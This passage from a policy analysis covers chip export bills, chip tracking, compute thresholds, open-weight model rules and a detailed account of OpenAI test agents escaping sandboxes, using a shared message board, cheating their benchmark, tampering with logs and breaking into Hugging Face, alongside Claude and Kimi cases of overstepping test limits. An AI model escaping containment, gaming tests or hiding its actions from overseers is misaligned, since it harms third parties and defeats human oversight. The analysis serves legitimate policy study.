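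Congress may soon turn part of this policy into statute. According to Faisal, three bills are on course to become part of the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century:

- The AI Overwatch Act would stop sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. It also covers remote access, and gives Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips.
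- Under the Chip Security Act, the Commerce Department would have to make some form of tracking compulsory for advanced AI chips sent to other countries, either of their location or through inventory checks.
- The MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of the machines that make advanced chips, and give allied governments 150 days to bring their own controls into line.

In July, Senator Jim Banks got the AI Overwatch Act into the Senate's version of the National Defense Authorization Act (WBIW, *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA*, 2026). Representative Brian Mast had introduced a House version of the act, modelled on the way Congress reviews arms sales. Also in July, China's government objected to the three measures as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026).

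Faisal writes that leaders of both chambers had agreed to include all three bills and were waiting only for Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee. Scott gave his support for the first time on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). The final text had not yet appeared, but negotiators had already softened one provision. An earlier draft banned ASML and similar companies from servicing restricted machines in China, whereas the new version would let them do so with US permission. A year earlier, Congress dropped another chip measure, the Gain AI Act, from the defence bill after Nvidia lobbied against it with White House support.

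The Overwatch Act would set by law controls that the Commerce Department can now change by itself, as it did in January. The other two address smuggling and chips made in China, both of which are ways around the controls. All three would slow Chinese developers, including any who wanted to build superintelligence, but none sets safety requirements for the models that companies train on lawfully purchased chips.

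### Finding out where a chip is

Nvidia has started to track chips before any law requires it. On 30 November it announced that "neoclouds" (young companies that mainly rent out AI chips) outside the United States must use its free Fleet Intelligence software, according to Martin's *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026). The software covers more than 100,000 chips and estimates their locations from server data and communication delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026).

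The delay is evidence of a chip's location because signals in optical fibre travel only about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a chip answers a server in Kuala Lumpur within four milliseconds, the signal had at most two milliseconds each way, so the chip is at most 400 kilometres away and can't be in China. An operator could delay the answer to make a chip look more distant, but nobody can make the signal travel faster. The chip also has to sign its answer with a secret key, so that a different chip closer to the server can't reply in its place.

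Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, that such methods are accurate to about 20 miles at best. That is enough to tell whether a chip is in Malaysia or China, but not which building it is in. The methods also can't show who is renting the chip or why. A smuggler can disconnect the chip, and someone then has to notice that it is missing and look for it. Nvidia has not given a date for its requirement, and it could drop the policy because it adopted it voluntarily.

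Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes a more ambitious system, in which chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model they are training. The developer would keep a record of the whole training run, and inspectors would repeat small parts of the run to check that the snapshots match. This could help enforce a superintelligence ban by revealing a large secret training run, but only if inspectors have access to the chips.

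| Control | Status in December 2026 | Who enforces it | What it can affect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licences for exporting chips | In force | US Commerce Department | Training and use of large models by foreign developers |
| Licences for renting chips to Chinese-owned companies | In force since November | US Commerce Department | The same, through the cloud |
| Notice of large training runs | In force in the EU | AI Office | Late discovery of models with systemic risk |
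| Suspension of Blackwell sales to China | Bill | US Commerce Department, with review by Congress | China's most capable future models |
| Compulsory tracking of exported chips | Bill | US Commerce Department | Smuggling |
| Fleet Intelligence | Company policy without a start date | Nvidia | Smuggling through neoclouds |
| Snapshots saved by chips | Research proposal | Nobody yet | Secret training runs |

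### How well computation measures danger

Export controls restrict chips, while the AI Act and the state laws count the operations a developer performs with them. In *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), Sara Hooker argues that the relationship between computation and risk is too uncertain and changes too fast for a fixed threshold to work well. The evidence for this has since become stronger.

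Better algorithms are the oldest part of the problem. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, compared more than 200 results from language models built between 2012 and 2023. They estimated that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to 14 months. If a capability needs 10^26 operations today, the amount needed after a given number of months is:

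10^26 × (1/2)^(months ÷ 8)

| Years from now | Halving every 5 months | Halving every 8 months | Halving every 14 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| 1 | 1.9 × 10^25 | 3.5 × 10^25 | 5.5 × 10^25 |
| 2 | 3.6 × 10^24 | 1.3 × 10^25 | 3.0 × 10^25 |
| 3 | 6.8 × 10^23 | 4.4 × 10^24 | 1.7 × 10^25 |
| 4 | 1.3 × 10^23 | 1.6 × 10^24 | 9.3 × 10^24 |

At the middle rate, a developer could train a model with this capability below the EU's threshold after about 27 months, in early 2029. After about four and a half years, a developer could do so with fewer than 10^24 operations, the limit that one draft treaty proposes. Ho and colleagues measured how well models predict text, so the rate for a specific skill such as hacking could be quite different. But Anthropic's example of a normal year, in which algorithms become three times as efficient, implies almost the same rate.

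Regulators would have to keep lowering the threshold to continue covering the same dangerous capability, which would bring more and more companies under the law. If they wanted to cover only the few leading developers, they would instead have to raise it as training runs grow, so a single threshold can't serve both purposes for long.

Developers also use computation differently now. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, reported in *Nature* in 2025 that turning its base model into the reasoning model R1 took 147,000 hours of chip time, mostly for reinforcement learning. This added about 5% to the 2.8 million hours, approximately, that training the base model had taken. When xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025, its chart showed about as much computation for reinforcement learning as for pretraining. The EU and California count both toward their thresholds. But a short period of reinforcement learning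 can greatly improve one skill, and a developer can add it long after anyone last compared the model with a threshold.

The training total doesn't include the computation used to run a model. In December 2024 the ARC Prize Foundation tested OpenAI's o3 on a set of visual puzzles. It scored 75.7% in a low-computation setting and 87.5% with 172 times as much computation. The training total was the same in both cases. The November export rule has the advantage of covering both training and running a model, because it limits how much computing power a customer can use at once.

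Distillation may be the most serious problem for thresholds. A developer trains a small model to imitate a large model's answers, which gives the small model much of the large one's ability without repeating the work that produced it. DeepSeek did this with about 800,000 examples, most of them written by its larger model R1. One of the resulting models, with 32 billion parameters, solved 72.6% of the problems in a difficult mathematics competition. When DeepSeek instead trained the same small model with large-scale reinforcement learning, without the examples, the model solved only 47%.

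If each example was about 5,000 tokens long, one pass through all of them would have taken:

6 × (3.2 × 10^10) × (4 × 10^9) ≈ 8 × 10^20 operations

That is less than a hundred-thousandth of California's threshold. Pretraining the small model on about 18 trillion tokens had already taken about 3.5 × 10^24 operations, so the total is also below the EU's threshold.

Distillation can also work across borders without any transfer of chips. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that three Chinese developers had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its models. Export controls still slow this down somewhat, since the developers need chips to train models on what they collect, but they need far fewer than the original developer did. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in 2025 also covered models distilled from a frontier model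 if the computation for them cost more than $5 million.

### A first filter, and the alternatives

Supporters of compute thresholds mostly accept these weaknesses. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argued in 2024 that regulators should use training computation only as an initial filter to select models for closer review, and should base the main safety requirements on other evidence. The EU comes close to this, since its threshold only creates a presumption.

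Timing supports the case for a computing threshold. The first model with a new dangerous ability usually comes from one of the largest training runs, so a threshold would cover it when nobody yet knows how to handle it. If cheaper models with the same ability follow two years later, regulators and defenders will have had two years to prepare. Companies can repair software flaws in that time, but the delay helps much less with biological weapons, because nobody could develop a vaccine in two years for every virus that someone might design.

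Some legislators use other criteria, such as California's revenue limit. In 2025, Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed applying laws to companies that spend heavily on AI research and development, whichever models they build. A spending test doesn't become outdated when algorithms improve, and it covers a company's unreleased models and internal practices. But it would not cover a small company that distils a dangerous model cheaply.

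The most direct criterion is what the model can do. A law could apply stricter rules to any model that passes a test of hacking or laboratory skills, however its developer trained it. But someone would have to choose which of the thousands of new models to test, and could test them only once they were at least partly trained. Models may also recognise a test and deliberately do badly on it, as Astra could when told to.

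Combining these criteria would work better than using any one alone. Computation is the only one a regulator can quantify before training begins, so it suits rules that require early notice. Test results are much better grounds for deciding which safeguards a model needs. A law that used only computation would increasingly exempt dangerous models because they took little computation to train.

### Beyond the reach of chip controls

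A chip licence covers who gets the hardware but very little of what happens afterwards. A bank and a spyware company can buy the same server, and a lawfully trained model can write code for both. Preventing misuse depends on models refusing harmful requests, account monitoring and criminal law. The Commerce Department's chip rules provide none of these.

Copies of a trained model are even harder to control. A model with 500 billion parameters takes up about 500 gigabytes at one byte per parameter, so it fits on an ordinary portable drive. One server with eight H200s has more than enough memory to run it. A Chinese company could rent about 94 such servers without reaching the November rule's limit, and a thief could keep one in an office. Taking away the original developer's chips would not affect any of these copies.

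## The July 2026 Hugging Face intrusion as a test of the rules

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The models behind the agents fell well short of superintelligence, so a ban on superintelligence would have allowed the models and the test. Export controls on chips didn't apply either, because OpenAI is an American company running its models in the United States. Any rule against what happened had to come from the state laws, the EU AI Act or OpenAI's own safety framework.

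### What happened

The test was ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI ran it in sandboxes, isolated computing environments that were supposed to have no direct internet access. It switched off the filters that normally stop its models from hacking, because these would have hidden what the models could do. Two models took part, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype, which was responsible for most of the activity. In updates to its first public statement on the incident, OpenAI (2026) describes the prototype as an internal model it never intended to release.

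The trouble had started two months earlier, according to OpenAI's August technical report. On 8 May an agent received a task it couldn't finish without the internet. It tried to get out through an internal service that supplies software to the sandboxes. The attempt failed but left a file behind. Four days later another agent left a note on the same service, asking for a file it needed. Other agents found such notes and added their own, until the service became a message board. By 26 May some agents had reached the internet, and a team at OpenAI had noticed both the messages and the forbidden connections.

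| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 June | Agents gain administrator control of the software service |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, but the staff on call advise that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | After the overloaded service fails, OpenAI discovers the takeover and shuts the service down |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its hacking tests |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet through a different flaw and start a new message board |
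| 10 July | An agent finds 14 exposed Hugging Face user credentials and shares them |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's production systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion |
| 19 July | OpenAI detects suspicious activity on its own network |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects it to the intrusion and informs Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible |

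*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes used the message board between 7 and 13 July. Within four hours they had a method of cheating that worked on every ExploitGym task. They then spent days trying to make the scoring program accept it, and also tried to tamper with logs. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

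The agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, obtained credentials for its internal systems and downloaded four private collections of code. They also opened five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The California State Assembly's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), a briefing paper for legislators, cites Hugging Face's count of 17,600 hacking actions in about four days. Most skilled hackers could have used the same methods, but no human could have worked as fast. The agents also got into four accounts on other online services, but nobody was hurt.

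Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face stopped the attack itself and disclosed it without knowing which model was behind it. OpenAI maintains that its own security team discovered the activity, but the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* says OpenAI claims it learned of its loss of control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. On either account, OpenAI found out roughly six days after the attack ended.

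### Was OpenAI required to report it to California?

Of the three state laws, only California's SB 53 was in force, because New York's and Illinois's start in 2027. All three define a critical safety incident in the same words, so an identical intrusion next year would raise the same problem. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) examined that definition soon after OpenAI's announcement.

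Three of the four kinds of incident require death, injury or massive damage, so they do not apply here. The fourth, deception, applies only if several conditions are all met.

One condition is that the model used deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. Arnold and Llerena found this arguable. The agents had bypassed their restrictions and tried to pass a test with stolen answers, but in July the public didn't know whether they had tried to hide it. The August investigation supplied evidence that they had. They tried to tamper with logs and, according to Mission Local, faked parts of their own activity records, so this condition now looks fairly easy to meet.

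The deception must also have occurred outside a test designed to provoke it. OpenAI designed ExploitGym to provoke hacking in a closed environment. As far as Arnold and Llerena knew, OpenAI had not planned for an attack on a real company, so the incident probably meets this condition too.

The last condition is that the incident demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk, meaning a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of over $1 billion in damage. Arnold and Llerena think this is the hardest to satisfy. The intrusion did little financial harm and fell far short of that scale, and almost any improvement in a model makes its potential mistakes more serious. However, the statute's list of ways to cause a catastrophe includes a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and a model that evades its developer's control, and these agents did both. The first such attack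 on a real company is arguably better evidence of danger than a high score on a laboratory test. But the agents were trying to get test answers, and a court would probably accept a developer's reasonable judgement that this didn't demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk.

The state agreed that OpenAI had no duty to report. According to CalMatters' hearing transcript, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026), Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services told legislators on 10 August that OpenAI "did not meet the threshold", but he didn't explain which condition was missing. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, then listed the thresholds of 50 deaths or injuries and a billion dollars. Neither she nor Snow mentioned deception. The investigators' evidence about the logs came out 16 days after the hearing.

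That order of events supports Arnold and Llerena's main criticism, that a report is meant to start an investigation, but officials can't decide whether an agent deceived its developer without one. Even if a report had been compulsory, California would have learned less from it than from OpenAI's voluntary announcement, because the law requires little more than a date and a short summary.

A duty to report the earlier failures would have been more useful. OpenAI's staff discovered on 5 July that agents had taken over an internal service. If a 72-hour deadline like New York's had applied to that discovery, OpenAI would have had to report it by 8 July, three days before the agents broke into Hugging Face's production systems. An official could at least have asked why the tests had resumed. California's 15-day deadline would have let OpenAI wait until 20 July, a week after the attack ended.

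### The EU AI Act

European rules set a lower threshold for reporting. The Code of Practice, which OpenAI signed, requires a first report of a serious cybersecurity breach within five days, even if nobody is injured. Counting from 20 July, when OpenAI linked its agents to the intrusion, the report was due by 25 July.

Whether the Act covered the models is less certain. GPT-5.6 Sol was already public, so the Commission can argue that OpenAI's duties for it continued during further testing. But the prototype carried out most of the attack, and OpenAI never intended to sell it. The Commission's broad reading of the Act is weakest for such a model, unless OpenAI built it on the same pretraining run as a model it sells. In practice, Sol's part in the attack may be enough to bring both models into OpenAI's report, because OpenAI could hardly have given the AI Office an honest account of it without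 mentioning the prototype.

Reports to the AI Office are confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI filed one about the Hugging Face intrusion. OpenAI filed none about the RubyGems incident in May. In November the Commission was still asking how many incidents there had been, which it wouldn't have needed to do if it had received complete reports. The July reporting deadline also passed before the Commission could enforce the duty to report.

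If the AI Office gets good reports, they could also help Americans. Arnold and Llerena point out that the Act lets the Commission share confidential information with countries outside the EU that have signed a confidentiality agreement. Under such an agreement, the US government could learn from the Commission about an accident in San Francisco that no American law required anyone to report.

### OpenAI's own framework

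OpenAI's Preparedness Framework reserves its strictest safeguards during development for models at the Critical level. OpenAI first treated a model as possibly Critical in August, so the framework didn't clearly require stronger containment for either of these two models in July.

This exposes a flaw in the design. Companies use tests like ExploitGym to find out which level a model has reached, so the model takes the test before the stricter safeguards apply, and with its filters off. A cautious company would contain every new model as if it had reached the highest level until tests showed otherwise.

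The intrusion also came close to OpenAI's description of a Critical model, one that can invent and carry out a whole attack by itself. The agents' goal was a high score, and they planned and carried out the intrusion themselves. OpenAI could reply that the methods weren't new, since Hugging Face found them ordinary. On 28 July, OpenAI promised to review the incident under the framework, but only after finishing its investigation.

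OpenAI concedes in its technical report that some early signals could have led to a faster response. It also believes that the guardrails on its public products would have recognised the attack as unsafe. Those guardrails had to be off for the test to measure anything, but monitoring that only alerts staff to trouble would not have distorted the results.

SB 53 makes it illegal for a large developer to break its published framework, so California could in theory have punished a breach without showing that anyone was hurt. But it would have needed a clear promise to enforce, and a state can't easily sue over a rule that the company wrote and later calls ambiguous. In February, a watchdog group had accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 when it released another model, GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI denied this. According to Fortune (2026), it said that a disputed statement in the model's safety report was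 meant to clarify ambiguous language in the Preparedness Framework.

OpenAI did let outsiders investigate, which no law required. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days on its premises and reported their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two of them work for METR and the third for Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. They state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond what the report points out. But according to Mission Local, they agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well it had responded, and could look only at the period from 26 June to 13 July. Greenblatt gives a shorter period, starting on 7 July. Both periods exclude May, when OpenAI's staff first saw the message board.

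According to The Decoder, METR has since said that a thorough investigation would need the ability to run the models involved, complete records of what they did, interviews with staff, and searches of the training data for similar behaviour. SB 53 gives California none of this. The AI Office has been able to demand access to models since August, though OpenAI could object that the Act doesn't cover the prototype.

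### Other incidents, same gap

Anthropic checked its own test logs after OpenAI's announcement. Kyla Guru, who works on cyber threats at the company, told the California hearing that it had reviewed about 141,000 logs and found three cases in which Claude models had entered real organisations' systems. The models did not have to escape the test environment, because the outside firm running the tests had left an internet connection open. Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access. The organisations had names very similar to those of the test's made-up targets.

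None of these cases was reportable under SB 53. In one case, a further reason was that the law's incident categories cover only frontier models, and Guru said that one of the models involved wasn't a frontier model. She suggested that legislators consider lowering the threshold.

In October, Anthropic disclosed more cases in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies, mostly by working around a restriction when it should have stopped. In one case from July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. Anthropic took two months to detect and report it, which the police called "unacceptable". The company considered the overall impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. A false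 tip could waste detectives' time or direct suspicion at an innocent person, but it doesn't deceive the developer or injure anyone in the way SB 53 requires.

The Australian case shows most clearly what can happen when an intrusion goes unreported. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, in June, and that the government didn't find out until September. The prime minister described the direct effects as minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable". California's SB 53 would probably not have helped even with a lower threshold, because developers report to the state and the law doesn't require them to tell the organisation whose system their model entered.

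### OpenAI's proposed amendment

On 3 August, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, called for a law that would force AI companies to disclose hacks by their agents. Eighteen days later, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to frontier models in training or evaluation, and to make developers monitor these models for potential serious incidents, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. It also asked for stronger cybersecurity throughout a model's development.

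OpenAI's narrow definition of a serious incident covered conduct that could bypass "a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information. The attack on Hugging Face fits this definition well, and so do at least some of Anthropic's three intrusions. The false police tip doesn't fit, because Claude used a public form and took no secrets. The agents' takeover of OpenAI's own software service was the best warning anyone had before the attack, but it probably doesn't fit either, since no outsider's information was at stake.

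The monitoring duty would do more good than the definition suggests. OpenAI's staff missed or underrated several signals between May and July, and a legal duty to watch for them would have made it harder for the company to resume testing on 7 July. The amendment apparently didn't pass. California's legislature was in the last days of its session when OpenAI asked for it, and in the autumn the Carnegie study of SB 53 still listed better incident reporting among the state's remaining tasks.

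Arnold and Llerena propose a broader test. Developers would report events that are unexpected, that reveal advanced abilities in areas such as hacking or biology, or that expose a failure of safety or security. They could send a brief notice first and the details after dealing with the emergency. The agency could adjust the list of reportable events by regulation as it learned which reports were useful. The test would have covered the message board in May and the takeover in June.

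A spokesperson for the Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that the law isn't meant to cover every security breach at an AI company. Officials might be overwhelmed by trivial reports, but the numbers so far are manageable. OpenAI later told the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. A small team could read 80 short notices and would probably spot a pattern that isn't visible in any single one.

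### California's lawsuit

Officials also turned to older laws not written for AI. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes how a coalition of state attorneys general demanded answers from OpenAI in August. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation in September, served a subpoena on 30 September, and sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco on 16 November.

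The suit rests on the Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and on public nuisance law, which covers interference with rights that a whole community shares, such as the safe use of a road. Bonta argues that the safe use of a computer connected to the internet is also such a right.

Bonta alleges that the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. He accuses the company of missing or ignoring signs of escape for weeks and of failing to follow its own internal policies, while assuring the public that it tested models under strict control. OpenAI had made public only 27 of the more than 80 losses of control. The complaint adds that OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas mainly with published material, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages.

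The state wants court orders to end the practices and remove the danger, repayment of money wrongly obtained, and any profits from the violations. It also asks for $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the penalties would come to:

80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000

Counting each of the 700 attacking agents instead would give $3.5 million. A court could also count another way, such as by the number of customers OpenAI misled. On either of the first two counts, though, the orders would matter far more than the penalties, because a judge could require specific precautions for testing, which SB 53 doesn't.

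OpenAI objects that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. Its fuller statement, quoted in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026), cites its technical report, the independent investigation, the organisations it has notified and the safeguards it has strengthened. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) also reports OpenAI's promise to keep working with the Attorney General on standards for the whole industry. The objection about being singled out may hurt OpenAI as much as it helps, because if all the leading laboratories know that their agents sometimes behave this way, OpenAI will find it harder to argue that nobody could have foreseen it.

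The claim that OpenAI misled people seems easier to prove, because the court can compare the company's public assurances with its own record of alerts that didn't stop the tests. The nuisance claim is harder because the state has to show a continuing danger to the public at large, when only a few organisations suffered a known intrusion and OpenAI has since rebuilt its test environment. The later incidents are the state's best evidence of a continuing danger.

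### Ordinary liability

Victims could also sue. In a negligence case, Hugging Face would have to prove that OpenAI owed it reasonable care, failed to take it, and thereby caused a loss. The warnings of May and June would be central to the question of what OpenAI should have expected. Criminal law fits less well. Bauer-Kahan noted at the hearing that a cyberattack by a person is a crime, but computer crimes usually require intent, and nobody at OpenAI intended to break into Hugging Face.

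General law has an advantage over the AI statutes because it has no threshold for computation, revenue or deaths, and it applies whether or not the model was ever on sale. A negligence claim could cover Claude Haiku as easily as OpenAI's prototype. But someone has to bring the claim. Hugging Face has worked closely with OpenAI since the attack and joined its programme for trusted security testers, and its losses may be too small to justify a long case against OpenAI.

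General law is also slow. California sued four months after the intrusion and still complained that it lacked basic facts, though it can now ask the court to order OpenAI to produce documents. A trial could take years, and by then developers will be testing much more capable models.

A lawsuit also needs a defendant. OpenAI ran the agents on its own computers, admitted they were its own, and had records of billions of their actions that investigators could search. If somebody had carried out the same attack with a downloaded model on rented chips, Hugging Face might never have learned whom to sue.

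## Models whose weights are published

An open-weight model is a model whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and modify. If somebody uses one to hack a company, the model's developer can't stop the attack and may never learn who is behind it. Open-weight models have already misbehaved as OpenAI's agents did. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, drew scrutiny in August 2026 after it escaped a test sandbox to find a benchmark's answers online (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). Its weights were public by then.

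### What a developer gives up

OpenAI runs GPT-6 Astra on its own servers, so it can screen requests, close suspicious accounts and switch the model off. A developer that publishes a model's weights has none of these controls over copies that run elsewhere. Taking down the download page doesn't delete those copies, and their users can remove the safeguards with further training.

That training takes little computation. Suppose someone collects 10,000 examples of a model complying with dangerous requests, each 1,000 tokens long, and uses them to retrain a model that uses 140 billion parameters per token:

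6 × (1.4 × 10^11) × 10^7 = 8.4 × 10^18 operations

One H100 chip at half its peak speed performs that many operations in under five hours, although a model this large needs many chips just to fit in memory. A modification this small also doesn't make the person a provider under the EU AI Act.

Hardware is a bigger obstacle than retraining. Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* download page lists 2.8 trillion parameters for that model. At one byte each, they would fill most of the memory of three servers with eight H200 chips each. Most people will therefore rent access from a hosting company. The software developer Willison (2026) reports that seven companies were offering K3 through the marketplace OpenRouter by 27 July, mostly at Moonshot's own price. A host can monitor its customers, but the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models and the three state laws apply to developers, not to a host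 that only runs someone else's model.

### Three releases and the rules that apply to them

Moonshot, the French company Mistral and Amazon all released strong open-weight models in late 2026. Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October and had published its weights by 5 November, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). Mistral lists Mistral Large 4 as open-weight in its documentation. The Next Web reported the release of its weights in late October and put the model's size at a trillion parameters. Amazon (2026) introduced Ergo on 1 December. *AWS Launches Amazon Ergo As Partners See Open-Weight AI Opportunity* (Millward, 2026) confirms that customers can download Ergo and run it on their own hardware.

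Estimating a model's training computation requires the number of parameters it uses per token and the number of training tokens. Ergo uses 55 billion of its 1.1 trillion parameters, or 5%, according to the software directory TrustList's *Ergo* page. Moonshot's earlier K2 used about 3%. The estimates below assume 3–5% for the other two models. For all three, they assume 36 trillion training tokens, the number that the Chinese company Alibaba reported for its Qwen3 models in 2025.

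| | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Mistral Large 4 | Ergo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's home | Beijing | Paris | Seattle |
| Parameters used per token | 84–140 billion | 30–50 billion | 55 billion |
| Estimated pretraining operations | 1.8–3.0 × 10^25 | 0.6–1.1 × 10^25 | 1.2 × 10^25 |
| Above the EU's threshold of 10^25? | Probably | Uncertain | Uncertain |
| Above the states' threshold of 10^26? | Probably not | Probably not | Probably not |
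| Developer's 2025 revenue above $500 million? | Probably not | Probably not | Yes |

These estimates could easily be wrong by a factor of two, and they leave out reinforcement learning. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as K3 with "substantially larger post-training compute", so its real total is higher. But even on the high estimate, the model would reach 10^26 only if Moonshot had used more than twice as much computation after pretraining as during it.

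If the estimates are roughly right, California's SB 53 required no transparency report for any of these models, and the New York and Illinois laws would not require one either. Amazon's revenue doesn't change this. If Amazon has trained another model with more than 10^26 operations, it needs a framework for its frontier models, but Ergo isn't one of them. Moonshot's next model could well cross the threshold. Moonshot would then have to publish basic information about the model and report critical safety incidents, but could still publish the weights. If its revenue stayed under $500 million, SB 53's penalty section wouldn't apply to it.

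EU law has a lower threshold but treats open-source models more leniently. Article 53(2) of the AI Act exempts their providers from writing technical documentation for the authorities and from preparing information for companies that build on the model. Article 54 also exempts providers outside the Union from appointing a representative there. Open-source providers still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. To qualify for the exemptions, a provider must publish the weights, the architecture and information on how to use the model, under a licence that lets anyone use, change and redistribute it. The exemptions don't apply to models that pose systemic risk, whose providers have all the duties of Articles 53 to 55.

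Publishing the weights isn't enough to qualify. Under the July licence for K3, which Willison quotes, a company that sells access to the model needs a separate agreement with Moonshot if the company's group earns more than $20 million in any 12 months. The Commission's guidelines treat such a compulsory commercial licence as disqualifying. Moonshot calls K3 "open weight", never "open source". K3.1 Pro also has a custom licence, and so does Ergo, as Amazon's *LICENSE.md* page shows.

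Kimi K3.1 Pro is therefore probably subject to the full systemic-risk duties in Europe. Ergo and Mistral Large 4 are so close to the threshold that their developers' actual figures would determine whether they cross it. The Commission could designate either model even if it is below the threshold. Mistral advertises Large 4 as state of the art in cybersecurity among open-weight models, which would give the Commission a reason to examine it.

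Mistral and Amazon would find it hard to ignore the Commission. Both signed the Code of Practice, Mistral has its headquarters in Paris, and Amazon sells to millions of Europeans. Moonshot was not among the first signatories. The Commission could fine it but might never collect, because the company is in Beijing. It could more easily press the companies that host Moonshot's models. The newsletter Interconnected argues that the K3 licence changed Moonshot's legal relationship with these hosts around the world. Regulators can at least see from the hosts' contracts who is selling access.

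Regulators cannot undo the release of a model's weights. The European Commission can order Mistral to withdraw a model from the market, and Mistral would probably obey, but everyone who had already downloaded the model could keep using it. The duty to report serious incidents is also weaker for these models, because the developer may never learn that its model was involved in one.

### How far open models trail the best closed ones

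Researchers usually measure the gap between open and closed models by how long ago the best closed model performed as well as today's best open one.

| Published | Measured by | Skill | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | General | About 3 months |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | General | 4 months |
| July 2026 | AISI | Cyberattacks | 4–7 months |
| October 2026 | Epoch AI | Cyberattacks | 6–7 months |

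Epoch AI's figures come from the research group's *Open-weight models* page. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that the lag in cyber capabilities had shrunk from its level of 6–10 months through most of 2025.

The newest evidence is AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (December 2026). The institute tested both models on new cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for a model to attack. They did about equally well on three ranges, and neither completed the hardest one. Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model, matched Mythos 5 about four months after Anthropic released it in June. AISI concluded that the gap had broadly held while the skill freely available to everyone had risen.

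If the gap continues, an open-weight model about as good at hacking as GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, would appear between January and April 2027. OpenAI guards against misuse of Astra with classifiers, account monitoring and restricted access for advanced security work. Users could run an open-weight equivalent without these safeguards.

Measuring the lag in months hides large differences between tasks. In Amazon's comparison, K3.1 Pro scored 63.3% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a coding test, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65.2%. On Amazon's own test of very long tasks, the best open-weight model, Ergo, scored 20.5%, while Fable 5.2 scored 72.6%. The gap on long tasks is reassuring for now, because an attack like the July intrusion takes days of sustained work.

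Open-weight developers trail the leading companies, which keep improving their models. If a superintelligence ban stopped those companies just below its limit, open-weight developers would probably catch up, and anyone with enough chips could then run the most capable lawful models.

### What the tests found

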